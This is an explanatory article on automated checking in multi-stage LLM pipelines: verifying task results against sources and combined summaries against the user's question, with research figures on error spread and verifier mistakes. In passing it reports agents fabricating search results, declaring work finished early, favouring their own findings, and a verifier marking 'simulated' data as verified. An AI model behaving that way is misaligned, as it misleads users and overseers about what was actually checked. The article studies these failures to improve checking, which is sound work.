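# Automated validation of multi-stage LLM pipelines: checking task results against sources and the combined summary against the question

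## How a chain of model calls is built, and the two kinds of check placed on it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. It can usually answer a question about one short document in a single call. A single call works less well when the question draws on hundreds of pages, or on pages that nobody has found yet. Many AI systems handle such questions with a pipeline, a chain of model calls in which later calls work on the output of earlier ones. One call might divide the question into parts. Other calls each take one part and produce a task result, such as notes on one document or the answer to one sub-question. A last call merges the task results into a combined summary, which is usually all the user reads.

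Mistakes can enter at any of these points and are hard to spot in a fluent summary, so developers build automated checks into the pipeline. Which mistakes a check can catch depends on where it runs, so this section describes the pipeline's layout first.

### Why systems split the work

The plainest reason to use several model calls is length. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the sources (the documents, pages, tables or files that serve as evidence) exceed that window, a developer who wants a single call has to cut the material or have a search tool select passages, and either can leave out relevant evidence. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes the trade-off in terms of generative steps, which can alter or add to text rather than only copy it. A system that retrieves passages and hands them to one model call has one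 generative step. A system that summarises a book section by section, and then summarises the summaries, can cover the whole book, but it has many generative steps, and each one can introduce errors. One process in the paper's experiments produced more than 100,000 intermediate outputs.

Breadth is another reason to split a task. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent (a model that uses tools in a loop) searched the companies one by one and failed, but a group of agents succeeded by dividing the companies among themselves. On Anthropic's internal research test, the group beat the single agent by 90.2%. Part of that gain comes from using more tokens, the word fragments that models process. Multi-agent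 systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a separate test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic advises against using multiple agents when the parts of a job depend heavily on one another.

Another reason to split a long job among separate agents is that some problems get worse the longer a model works in one context window. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists three for Claude. It may stop early and declare the job done, for instance after 35 of 50 items in a security review. It tends to prefer its own findings when asked to judge them. It also gradually loses track of the original instructions, because the system condenses its earlier work to save space and each condensation drops details. Separate agents with narrow goals and fresh context windows reduce all three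 problems, and Claude's preference for its own findings is a direct reason to have a separate agent do the checking.

### The usual roles

*Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a typical layout. A planner reads the question and writes a section-by-section plan. For each section, a researcher searches the web and assembles a package of findings, evidence, figures and references. A writer composes the report from these packages. A verifier inspects the output of each stage and accepts or rejects it. Some designs divide the work among more roles. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research agent with twelve, including a searcher that runs the queries and a reader that extracts findings, each with a word-for-word quotation.

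One model can fill several roles. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as planner, researcher and verifier, with different instructions for each.

Anthropic's research product is a deployed example of this pattern. According to Anthropic, a lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory store, because anything beyond 200,000 tokens would drop out of its context window. It then starts three to five subagents at a time, each with its own research task, and Anthropic estimates that running agents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). The subagents search, assess what they find and report back. The lead agent combines their findings and decides whether more research is needed. When it has enough, the system passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which goes through the documents and the report to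 identify where citations belong.

Attaching a source to a sentence and deciding whether the source supports it are separate tasks. Anthropic's later tool for the same purpose, the deep-research command in its programming product Claude Code, has an explicit step for the second task. According to Anthropic's documentation, agents cross-check claims before the report appears, and the report omits those that fail. If the agents could not check a claim, for example because of a technical error, the report lists it as unverified rather than refuted.

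### Task checks and summary checks

A task check tests whether the source, meaning the document or data that the step worked from, supports the task result. The system usually first breaks the result into claims, which are self-contained statements that a verifier can judge one at a time. Metropolitansky and Larson allow three verdicts on a claim. "Fully supported" means that a careful reader would infer the whole claim from the source without outside knowledge. "Not fully supported" covers everything from a claim that the source contradicts to one with a single part that the source doesn't address. "Inconclusive" applies when sources are ambiguous or conflict with one another.

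A summary check, run at the end of the pipeline, tests whether the combined summary agrees with the task results and whether it answers the user's question. A summary can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

In Zhang and colleagues' system, a verifier checks each research package for claim support, consistent numbers and references, and coverage of the plan's goals, and sends failures back to the researcher. Later passes check the finished report's citations and the consistency between its sections. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes a feature in which one model plans, retrieves and drafts, and a second model reviews the draft. This single reviewer both requires a reliable source and a precise citation for every key claim and checks whether the report satisfies the request. In Microsoft's own tests, graded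 by another model, breadth and depth of analysis improved most (3.33 points) and factual accuracy somewhat less (2.58). Because the reviewer also rewrites the draft, these figures do not isolate the effect of checking.

Software engineers have long paired each level of a design with a test of matching scope, and *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) applies that arrangement to LLM agents. Its unit verifier compares a step's outcome with its instruction, its integration verifier compares the assembled intermediate results with the plan, and its acceptance verifier compares the final answer with the request. The acceptance check is the half of the summary check that developers can most easily forget, because a text that matches all its inputs looks finished.

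Afoud and Wu also distinguish two ways to carry out a check. A gate is ordinary code that applies a rule, such as requiring that a number in the answer appear somewhere in the retrieved text. A judge is a model that answers one question about the output. A gate needs no model calls and always returns the same result for the same input, but it misses any error its rule does not cover.

### A worked example

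The following example is invented. A user asks which of three cities cut the emissions of its buses by the largest share from 2019 to 2024. The pipeline assigns one task to each city, and the sources contain these figures:

| City | 2019 (tonnes) | 2024 (tonnes) | Cut in tonnes | Cut as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| B | 900 | 720 | 180 | 20% |
| C | 200 | 130 | 70 | 35% |

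The right answer is City C.

Suppose the model working on City B returns 540 tonnes for 2024, but that number is the city's target for 2030. Attaching a real value to the wrong date is a misattribution. The last call then computes a cut of 360 tonnes out of 900, or 40%, and the summary names City B.

A summary check finds nothing wrong here. The summary agrees with the task results, 40% is the largest of the three shares, and the text answers the question. Only the task check has the City B document in front of it and can notice that 540 belongs to 2030. Even then it has to read the label next to the number. A gate that merely searches the document for "540" will find it and pass the result. (A verifier that compared the summary directly with the original documents could catch the mistake too, at the price of reading them all again.)

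Now suppose that all three task results are correct, but the last call ranks the cities by tonnes. The summary reports that City B made the largest cut, 180 tonnes. Every task check correctly passes, and the comparison with the task results may pass too, since City B did cut the most tonnes. Checking the summary against the user's question reveals the error, because the user asked which city cut its emissions by the largest share. If the summary had said that City B made the largest cut by share, it would have answered the right question incorrectly. The comparison with the task results could then have caught the error, since their figures put City C first.

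So a pipeline with only task checks would deliver the ranking by tonnes, and one with only a summary check would report the 2030 target as a result for 2024. Running both checks could catch both errors, though the verifier may still make mistakes.

### Faithful and factual

Neither check is built to find errors in the sources themselves. Suppose the document for City C misprints the 2024 figure as 130 tonnes, when the true figure is 180. In that case City C cut its emissions by 10%, and the right answer is City A. The pipeline's answer is wrong even though the task result matches its source and the summary matches the task results.

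The usual terms for this are faithful and factual. A statement is faithful if the text that the step received supports it, whether or not that text is true, and factual if it is true of the world. For these checks, a hallucination is content that the step's inputs do not support, even if it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news article about a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the detail was unfaithful because the article never mentioned the year. When models of the time added information from outside the article, it was wrong in over 90% of cases.

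Verifiers can confuse the two standards, with large consequences. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define them as two tests that compare an answer with a reference text. An answer fails the faithfulness test if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails the factual test if it contains any claim that the reference contradicts, or any specific claim that is false. The tests give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail that is not in the reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "Paris, which lies on the Seine", the answer fails the faithfulness test but passes the factual test.

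The researchers had a person label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then had several LLM judges label the same answers. With instructions worded in terms of faithfulness, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the person had accepted. With instructions that distinguished claims the reference contradicted from claims it merely didn't mention, that number fell to 76, but the number of wrong answers GPT-5.4 accepted rose from 4 to 47 out of 401. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, and its mistaken flags fell from 84 to 54.

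Most of GPT-5.4's apparent mistakes, then, came from applying a standard it wasn't meant to apply. Faithfulness is often the right standard for a pipeline that works from given documents, as Valjakka and colleagues accept, but a developer has to choose it deliberately and interpret the error rates by that standard.

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can go wrong in two directions. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong claims that it passes. Its false rejection rate is the share of correct claims that it flags. Take an invented set of 100 claims, 10 of them wrong:

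| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Correct claims | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The check accepts 4 of the 10 wrong claims, a false acceptance rate of 40%, and rejects 9 of the 90 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. Of the 85 accepted claims, 4 are wrong, or 4.7%, compared with 10% before the check. Of the 15 flagged claims, only 6 are wrong.

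Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a verifier. This one classifies 87 of the 100 claims correctly, but a verifier that accepted every claim would get 90 right without catching any errors.

The value of a flag also depends on how common errors are. Let *p* be the share of claims that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong claims that the verifier catches, and *f* its false rejection rate. The share of flags that are right is then

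*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 10%, *d* at 60% and *f* at 10%, this gives the 40% in the table. If only 2% of 1,000 claims are wrong, the same verifier catches 12 of the 20 wrong ones and flags 98 of the 980 correct ones, so about one flag in nine is right.

The same arithmetic applies to real checkers. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for invented entries in bibliographies, and took 2% as a realistic share of such entries. At that share, the best tools find one invented entry for every 6 to 10 flags. The most aggressive tools detect at least 87% of invented entries, but find fewer than one for every 35 flags. Part of the reason for the false flags is that agents with search tools flag any entry missing from even one database.

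Whether false rejections or false acceptances do more harm depends on the pipeline. A false rejection leads to a repeated step or the loss of a true statement, while a false acceptance passes an error, marked as verified, to the next step or the user. Some evidence suggests that models checking their own answers lean towards false acceptance. In tests on questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that the odds of a mistaken verdict were about 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

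## How an error in one step reaches the final summary

When a check accepts a wrong task result, the next step takes it as input and usually has nothing to compare it with. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives an example from financial analysis. A model extracting figures from Boeing's accounts reports the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The next model uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose 8.3% in a year. A third attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. A reviewing model, which has no access to the accounts, then approves the text as well reasoned. The numbers in the example imply that costs actually fell by about 4%.

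A check that compares each step only with the step before it would miss most of this, because 8.3% does follow from $71.2 billion. In *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, Mishra (2026) treats it as the defining feature of such failures that every output is false even though it is consistent with its input. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model answers from documents that a search tool has fetched.) A task check therefore has to compare the result with the source.

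### How an error changes on the way

An error usually changes form as it moves through the pipeline. In the Boeing example, the pipeline used the wrong number to calculate a growth rate, then wrote an explanation based on that rate. A verifier could look up $71.2 billion in the accounts, but to check the 8.3% growth rate it would have to find both years' figures and redo the calculation.

When a step shortens the notes it receives, it can delete the words that would expose an error. In the bus example from the previous section, the notes on City B might have read "540 tonnes (2030 target)". If a later step shortens this to "540 tonnes", the notes no longer show that the figure is a target. Hedges can be lost in the same way. If one step writes that something is "possibly" true and the next drops "possibly", the step after that may treat the statement as settled. Mishra calls this a confidence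 inflation cascade.

An error can also seem to gain support. Suppose one step puts the 540-tonne figure in a table and another puts it in a paragraph. The model writing the summary then receives two passages that agree, although both come from the same faulty note.

### The simplest model of compounding

Suppose a pipeline has *n* steps, and each adds an error with probability *p*, regardless of what happens in the others. The chance that every step goes right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is

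1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With five steps and a 5% error rate, this is 22.6%. With twenty steps it is 64%.

If a check after each step catches 60% of errors, and the pipeline repairs every error the check catches, the remaining error rate per step is 5% × 0.4 = 2%. The chance of at least one error in five steps then falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

A single check at the end would do just as well in this model. If it caught and repaired 60% of the faulty summaries, about 9% of all summaries would still be faulty (22.6% × 0.4). The reasons to check early are ones the formula leaves out, mainly that an error may become harder to recognise as later steps rework it.

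### Why the steps are not independent

The formula also assumes that an error in one step doesn't affect the chance of an error in another. This doesn't hold in real pipelines, where later steps sometimes repair errors, while steps that share a model or an input tend to make the same errors.

If two models read the same document and each is wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong in 1 of 400 cases when their errors are independent. If they always fail on the same passages, both are wrong in 1 of 20 cases, and their agreement is no evidence that they are right. For five steps that always fail together, the chance of at least one error is only 5%, compared with the 22.6% the formula gives for independent errors. But when they do fail, all five are wrong, and no disagreement between them reveals the error.

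In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in questions that require several documents to answer. They tested three Qwen models and six ways of connecting agents, including a simple chain, voting and debate. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, yet it lost 21 to 33 points when the agents shared one. If one model fills every role, a blind spot in that model should act much like an error in a shared input, though they did not test this directly.

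Yu and colleagues also built a better model than the formula above. They measured how each agent responds to an error in its input, then combined these responses along the connections between agents. The model's ranking of the experimental conditions by how far errors spread had a correlation of 0.84 with the observed ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. Predicting the final effect directly from the planted error gave a correlation of 0.47.

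### When later steps repair errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that later agents repaired errors more than they amplified them. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten general topics, such as vaccines and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into claims and used reference facts and a model's judgement to score them from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less factual support. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

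They also matched claims between consecutive answers:

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Error weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Error kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Error made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Correct claim spoiled or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Meaning changed in another way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

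Part of the improvement came at the expense of true content, and factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains.

The headline fall in the score is hard to interpret because the averages by model match the averages by position exactly. GPT-5.3 evidently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third, so the last answers may have scored better partly because LLaMA wrote them. In a separate comparison of different orders, GPT-5.3's final answers scored 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, depending on the order of the other two models, compared with about 0.418 when it went first. This suggests some real repair, though less than the headline fall implies. The paper also describes chains with planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but gives no separate results for them.

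These conditions made errors easier to correct, because a later model could draw on what it had learned about photosynthesis or DNA in training. Its training is unlikely to have covered a figure from an obscure report that only an earlier step has processed.

Measurements of how errors spread can also be wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and some of them had false information, such as the wrong airport. The judge model counted an agent's report of a teammate's mistake as a hallucination, so an agent that caught an error looked as if it had spread it.

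### Following planted errors through a chain

Singh and Pawar tested a pipeline in which errors were much harder to repair. It had four agents in a row: a researcher that extracted figures from company filings, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. Each later agent received only the text from the one before it. Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures in the first agent's output, most of them by 15 to 40%, then looked for the false figures at every stage.

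GPT-4o, judging plausibility without the filings, detected 72.0% of the 346 false figures in the first agent's notes, 60.4% in the analysis, 53.2% in the written narrative and 50.9% in the final report. The detection rate of a program that compared numbers with the correct values fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to errors becoming harder to detect. Some of the decline may instead be due to later agents leaving false figures out, since the rates count omitted figures as undetected. In a second experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the agents, only 65.9% of the false figures were still in the text at the writing stage.

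That second experiment compared ways of placing the checks. Without checks, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report. With one check at the end, 58.4% did, and with a check after each of the first three agents, 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than their presence. But the end check could only flag errors, because no agent came after it to correct them, so its result was bound to be close to the result without checks. The early checks could also compare figures with the benchmark's correct values, which a pipeline in real use would have to find in its sources. The experiment still shows that early checks work well when their corrections reach the later steps.

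It also shows that repeating the same kind of check may add little. The check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the false figures, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. If the checks had been independent, they would have missed about 11% of the false figures, given their individual catch rates. They missed 23% because they used the same method and largely missed the same errors.

At each of five stages, Mishra's system, CHARM, compares the output with the documents retrieved at the start and checks for shifts in meaning between stages and for confidence that rises without new support. Mishra tested it on 1,500 runs of a GPT-4o pipeline with planted errors, including false documents, misleading reasoning and deleted hedges. CHARM detected 89.4% of the errors and raised a false alarm on 5.3% of clean runs. A check on the final output alone detected 24.3%, and the model's review of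 its own answer detected 12.8%. CHARM's figure counts only errors detected no more than one stage after they entered. A check on the final output can rarely meet that standard, so the gap may partly reflect the scoring.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. In a small pilot on 50 runs with natural errors, CHARM flagged 38. Manual inspection found an error carried from stage to stage in 34 of those 38. In the 12 runs it did not flag, the error first appeared in the final synthesis, where only a check on the finished answer could have caught it.

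### Damage over many steps

Longer chains give errors more chances to accumulate. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured damage to documents using pairs of opposite editing tasks. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per spending category, then merges the files in a fresh session. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference in content counts as damage. Ten pairs in a row make 20 steps, each using the previous step's output. The researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including recipes, computer code and music notation.

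After 20 steps, the three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had damaged an average of 25% of the content, compared with 50% across all 19 models. Longer documents fared worse. GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% in documents ten times as long. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder for a reader to notice.

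About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, each a drop of at least 10 percentage points in one pair of edits. GPT 5.4 had such a failure in 13.9% of runs during the first pair. With the same independent risk in each of the ten pairs, the compounding formula predicts that about 78% of runs would have had one by the end, but only 55.2% did. A likely reason is that the risk differs between documents. Most models got through all 20 steps on Python code with almost no loss, so failures were concentrated in the harder fields. When risk varies in this way, a single average error rate overstates how many runs go wrong and doesn't show which kinds of document are likely to fail.

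Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by the same researchers, describes the study as a controlled test of how well information is preserved. The tasks were edits rather than summaries, and no verifier checked the steps, so the rates do not apply directly to a research pipeline. They also become outdated quickly. GPT 4o preserved 14.7% of the content, while GPT 5.4, released about 16 months later, preserved 71.5%.

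### Evidence that agents have but do not use

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks, and traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it. They used a language model, Claude, to annotate the runs, and have not yet measured its agreement with people following the same instructions. For 88 of the runs, a person had already marked the decisive mistake. Claude placed the origin of the failure within one step of that mark in 52 of them, and earlier than the mark in 37. The two labels can differ because a bad assumption in a plan can come before the action that makes failure certain.

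The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. Of the errors, 42% began as wrong decisions made with adequate information, and another 26% began as fabrications, such as a lookup result for a search that no agent had run.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence of the error appeared before the run failed. Agents ignored it in 88% of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

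Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so these shares do not show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. If an agent had noticed the evidence and fixed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the study. The figures do show that many of these failures were avoidable with information the system already had. Claude judged that an independent verifier reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, but nobody has tested this by rerunning the systems with such a verifier.

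Many of the systems had some form of verification. Claude labelled 44 of the runs "incorrect verification", meaning that a check had approved something wrong. The original errors were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. Asking where a claim came from could have exposed the fabrications, and rereading the original page or file could have exposed the misread observations. Neither check would have helped when a garbled handoff had set the agents to work on the wrong task. The verifier needed to see the user's original question to catch that error.

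## Checking the claims in a task result against the source text

A task check usually has five steps. The verifier splits the task result into claims, restores any context lost in the split, selects the source passages relevant to each claim, judges whether they support it, and combines the verdicts into a score. Mistakes in the early steps limit what the later ones can catch, because a claim missed during splitting is never checked.

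Two research tools made this procedure common. FActScore (2023) broke biographies into single facts and checked each one against retrieved documents. SAFE (2024) extended the method to other long answers and searched the web for evidence. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), which describes a cheaper checker, notes that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts. Comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

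### Extracting the claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method for extracting claims. It takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and has a language model process each sentence in three stages, with the neighbouring sentences as context.

In the selection stage, the model removes content that can't be verified. From a sentence about the "iconic" American flag with its 50 stars and 13 stripes, it should remove only "iconic". In the disambiguation stage, the model looks for ambiguous wording. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies benefited in both fields, or that each benefited in one. If the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation, the model rewrites the sentence to make it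 explicit. Otherwise Claimify sets the whole sentence aside, including any clear parts. In the decomposition stage, the model turns what remains into standalone claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

A pipeline that uses this method should count the sentences set aside as unchecked. If it reports only the share of extracted claims that passed, an ambiguous sentence can reach the user without a verdict or any effect on the score.

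Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for all of them:

| Method | Extracted claims that follow from the original text | Verifiable details that the claims cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore almost never distorted the text, but its claims left out 44% of the verifiable details, so a verifier working from them would never check those details. Claimify left out about one in eight of these details. DnD covered the most, but about one in nine of its claims added or changed something.

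Missing context is harder to measure, because a claim can look complete and still mislead the verifier. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulation. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense by itself, but a search might find that he opposes regulating healthcare, and the verifier would then reject a claim that was correct in context. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore checked each claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible. When the evidence came from Google Search, the added context reversed the verdict on 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 11.9% to 13.0% of the other methods' claims.

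Restoring a claim's missing context matters less when the verifier already has the right document. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, rewriting claims to restore their context left GPT-4's accuracy unchanged and slightly lowered that of most trained checkers. The paper suggests that the claim and document usually shared enough context for the model to guess what a pronoun referred to. It still expects rewriting to matter when a system has to search for evidence.

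An extractor can also silently correct an error. If a task result gives the wrong date for a famous event, the extractor may write the right date into the claim, and the verifier then approves a statement that isn't in the result. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by telling the extractor to copy claims exactly, however implausible. That instruction conflicts with restoring context, which requires some rewriting. Claimify's brackets are a reasonable compromise, because they show which words the extractor added. The same system extracts at most ten claims from a response, so some claims in a long task result would go unchecked.

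### What splitting can damage

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove the relation between them. In the bus example, an extractor might split the invented sentence "City C's emissions fell because it bought electric buses" into "City C's emissions fell" and "City C bought electric buses". The source may support both claims even if it attributes the fall to a cut in services, so checking them separately would miss the unsupported causal claim. Splitting can also drop qualifiers such as "in a pilot" or "among large firms", leaving a broader claim than the author made.

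Extraction errors may have only a modest effect on scores when the extractor is good. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 text segments and the claims extracted from them. Eleven segments (9%) had problems. Five had small changes of meaning, three had incomplete splits, two had unresolved references such as pronouns, and one had uninformative claims. Correcting these errors changed the scores of the affected segments by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 averaged over all 120.

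Even a clean split does not always improve verdicts. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found that some earlier studies reported gains from splitting and others reported losses. Experiments on particular systems suggest when to expect each.

Splitting a claim into parts helps when only one part is wrong. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), strong evidence for two of three parts can outweigh a contradiction in the third and lead the judge to accept the whole claim. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same pattern in multi-part claims that the extractor had not split.

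The gain from splitting a claim depends on finding evidence for each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. Pairing every part with the evidence for the whole claim made almost no difference. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered the score by 0.07. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that splitting numerical claims into sub-questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and the model's reasoning drifted towards them.

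False rejections also compound over facts, as errors do over steps. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts, independently of one another, and one rejected fact is enough to reject a claim, it rejects a correct claim with four facts 18.5% of the time. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a system that checks whether a cited page supports a claim. Splitting claims into finer facts lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the model, so the system now checks each claim whole.

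In the *MiniCheck* tests, splitting each sentence into two to four facts changed GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points but multiplied the number of checks. Splitting sentences of ordinary length may therefore not be worth the extra checks when the judge is capable. Splitting is easier to justify for a long paragraph, where a judge can miss one wrong detail among many correct ones, and for a pipeline that must identify which detail failed.

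### Selecting evidence and combining verdicts

When the source is short, the judge can read all of it. For a long source, a search tool usually picks a few passages, and the judge's verdict depends on that choice. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, gave their verifier the five passages most similar to each claim. Restricting the search to the relevant guideline section raised the share of flags that were right from 46.8% to 50.6%. (A passage can also match the claim's words while describing another patient group or year, a problem that the next section takes up.)

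The verifier then needs a rule for checking a claim against several documents. *MiniCheck* compares the claim with each document separately and accepts it if any one of them supports it. This rule rejects claims that need two documents together to support them. Each extra document also gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong claim. AtomCite is stricter and bases its verdict only on the page that the answer cites. If that page doesn't support the claim, the system checks up to two pages in either direction, but only to suggest a better citation.

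The verifier can combine verdicts with a strict rule or an average. *CREDENCE* uses a strict rule, under which one contradicted part makes the whole claim contradicted, and one part without enough evidence leaves an otherwise supported claim undecided. An average gives partial credit, so a task result with 19 supported claims out of 20 scores 95%. That score may suit a comparison between two pipelines, but it is a poor basis for passing the result to the next step if the unsupported claim is the number the user asked for.

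### Three kinds of judge

A trained entailment model takes a passage and a claim and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the passage supports the claim. Because it does only this job, it can be small. The largest version in the original *MiniCheck* work has 770 million parameters. To train it, the researchers had GPT-4 write, for each fact in a claim, two sentences that supported the fact only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the pairs. Leaving out one sentence gave a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. The model learned from such examples to look for every part of a claim and to connect separate sentences.

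In 2024, running it on about 13,000 test claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4, and its accuracy was nearly the same (74.7% against 75.3%). But it outputs only a score, so users cannot see which part of a claim failed, and it was trained only on English. Entailment models can also do badly on text unlike their training examples. When Metropolitansky and Larson used an older entailment model to judge whether extracted claims followed from the sentences they came from, its judgments differed from their own labels on 12 or 32 of 80 claims, depending on the set-up. Judgments from a prompted GPT-4o differed on five.

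A prompted language model receives the claim, the passages and written instructions, and can return a verdict with a reason. The cardiology verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, had to label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable", name the most relevant passage and give a one-sentence reason. Writing, checking and correcting an answer cost about 1.7 cents per run. A prompted model is easy to adapt, but Valjakka and colleagues found that its verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions. The verdicts can also change when someone repeats the check.

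In the cardiology study, a single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors that the audit confirmed, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Some of that difference may come from the answers rather than the verifier, because the design suggests that each run began with a new answer. If so, some of the errors a run "missed" were never in its answer.

Deterministic matching is a gate that checks whether a string or number from the claim appears in the source, which takes almost no computation. It suits word-for-word quotations, names and identifiers. It can miss paraphrases, such as "a quarter" in the source for "25%" in the claim, and it accepts a number that appears in the source with another meaning, like the 540-tonne target in the bus example.

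Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give counts for one such rule. Their commercial checker of the same name runs several tests, one of which compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. On 29,320 claims, this rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. The test included far more supported claims than unsupported ones, and the rule rejected a little under 0.5% of each group, so relative to group size its benefit and harm roughly cancelled out.

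### Setting the threshold

The developer has to pick a threshold to turn an entailment model's score into a verdict. The verifier accepts a claim that scores 0.62 if the threshold is 0.5 and rejects it if the threshold is 0.7. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong claims, which lowers the false acceptance rate, but it also rejects more correct claims, which raises the false rejection rate. Reducing both rates at once takes a better judge or better evidence.

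The threshold gives less control than this suggests when scores cluster near 0 and 1. According to *MiniCheck*, most checkers behave this way, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. The same threshold can also mean very different things for different models. Qian and colleagues tested verifiers on 928 citations to pages of scanned documents, of which 318 were correct and the rest contained planted errors. The false acceptance rates for the trained models below follow from the accuracy and recall that they report:

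| Verifier | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (trained, threshold 0.5) | 67% | about 2% |
| MiniCheck (trained, threshold 0.5) | 43% | about 4% |
| DeBERTa-NLI (trained, threshold 0.5) | 19% | about 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one prompt | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one prompt | 9% | 23% |
| AtomCite with GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% | about 6% |

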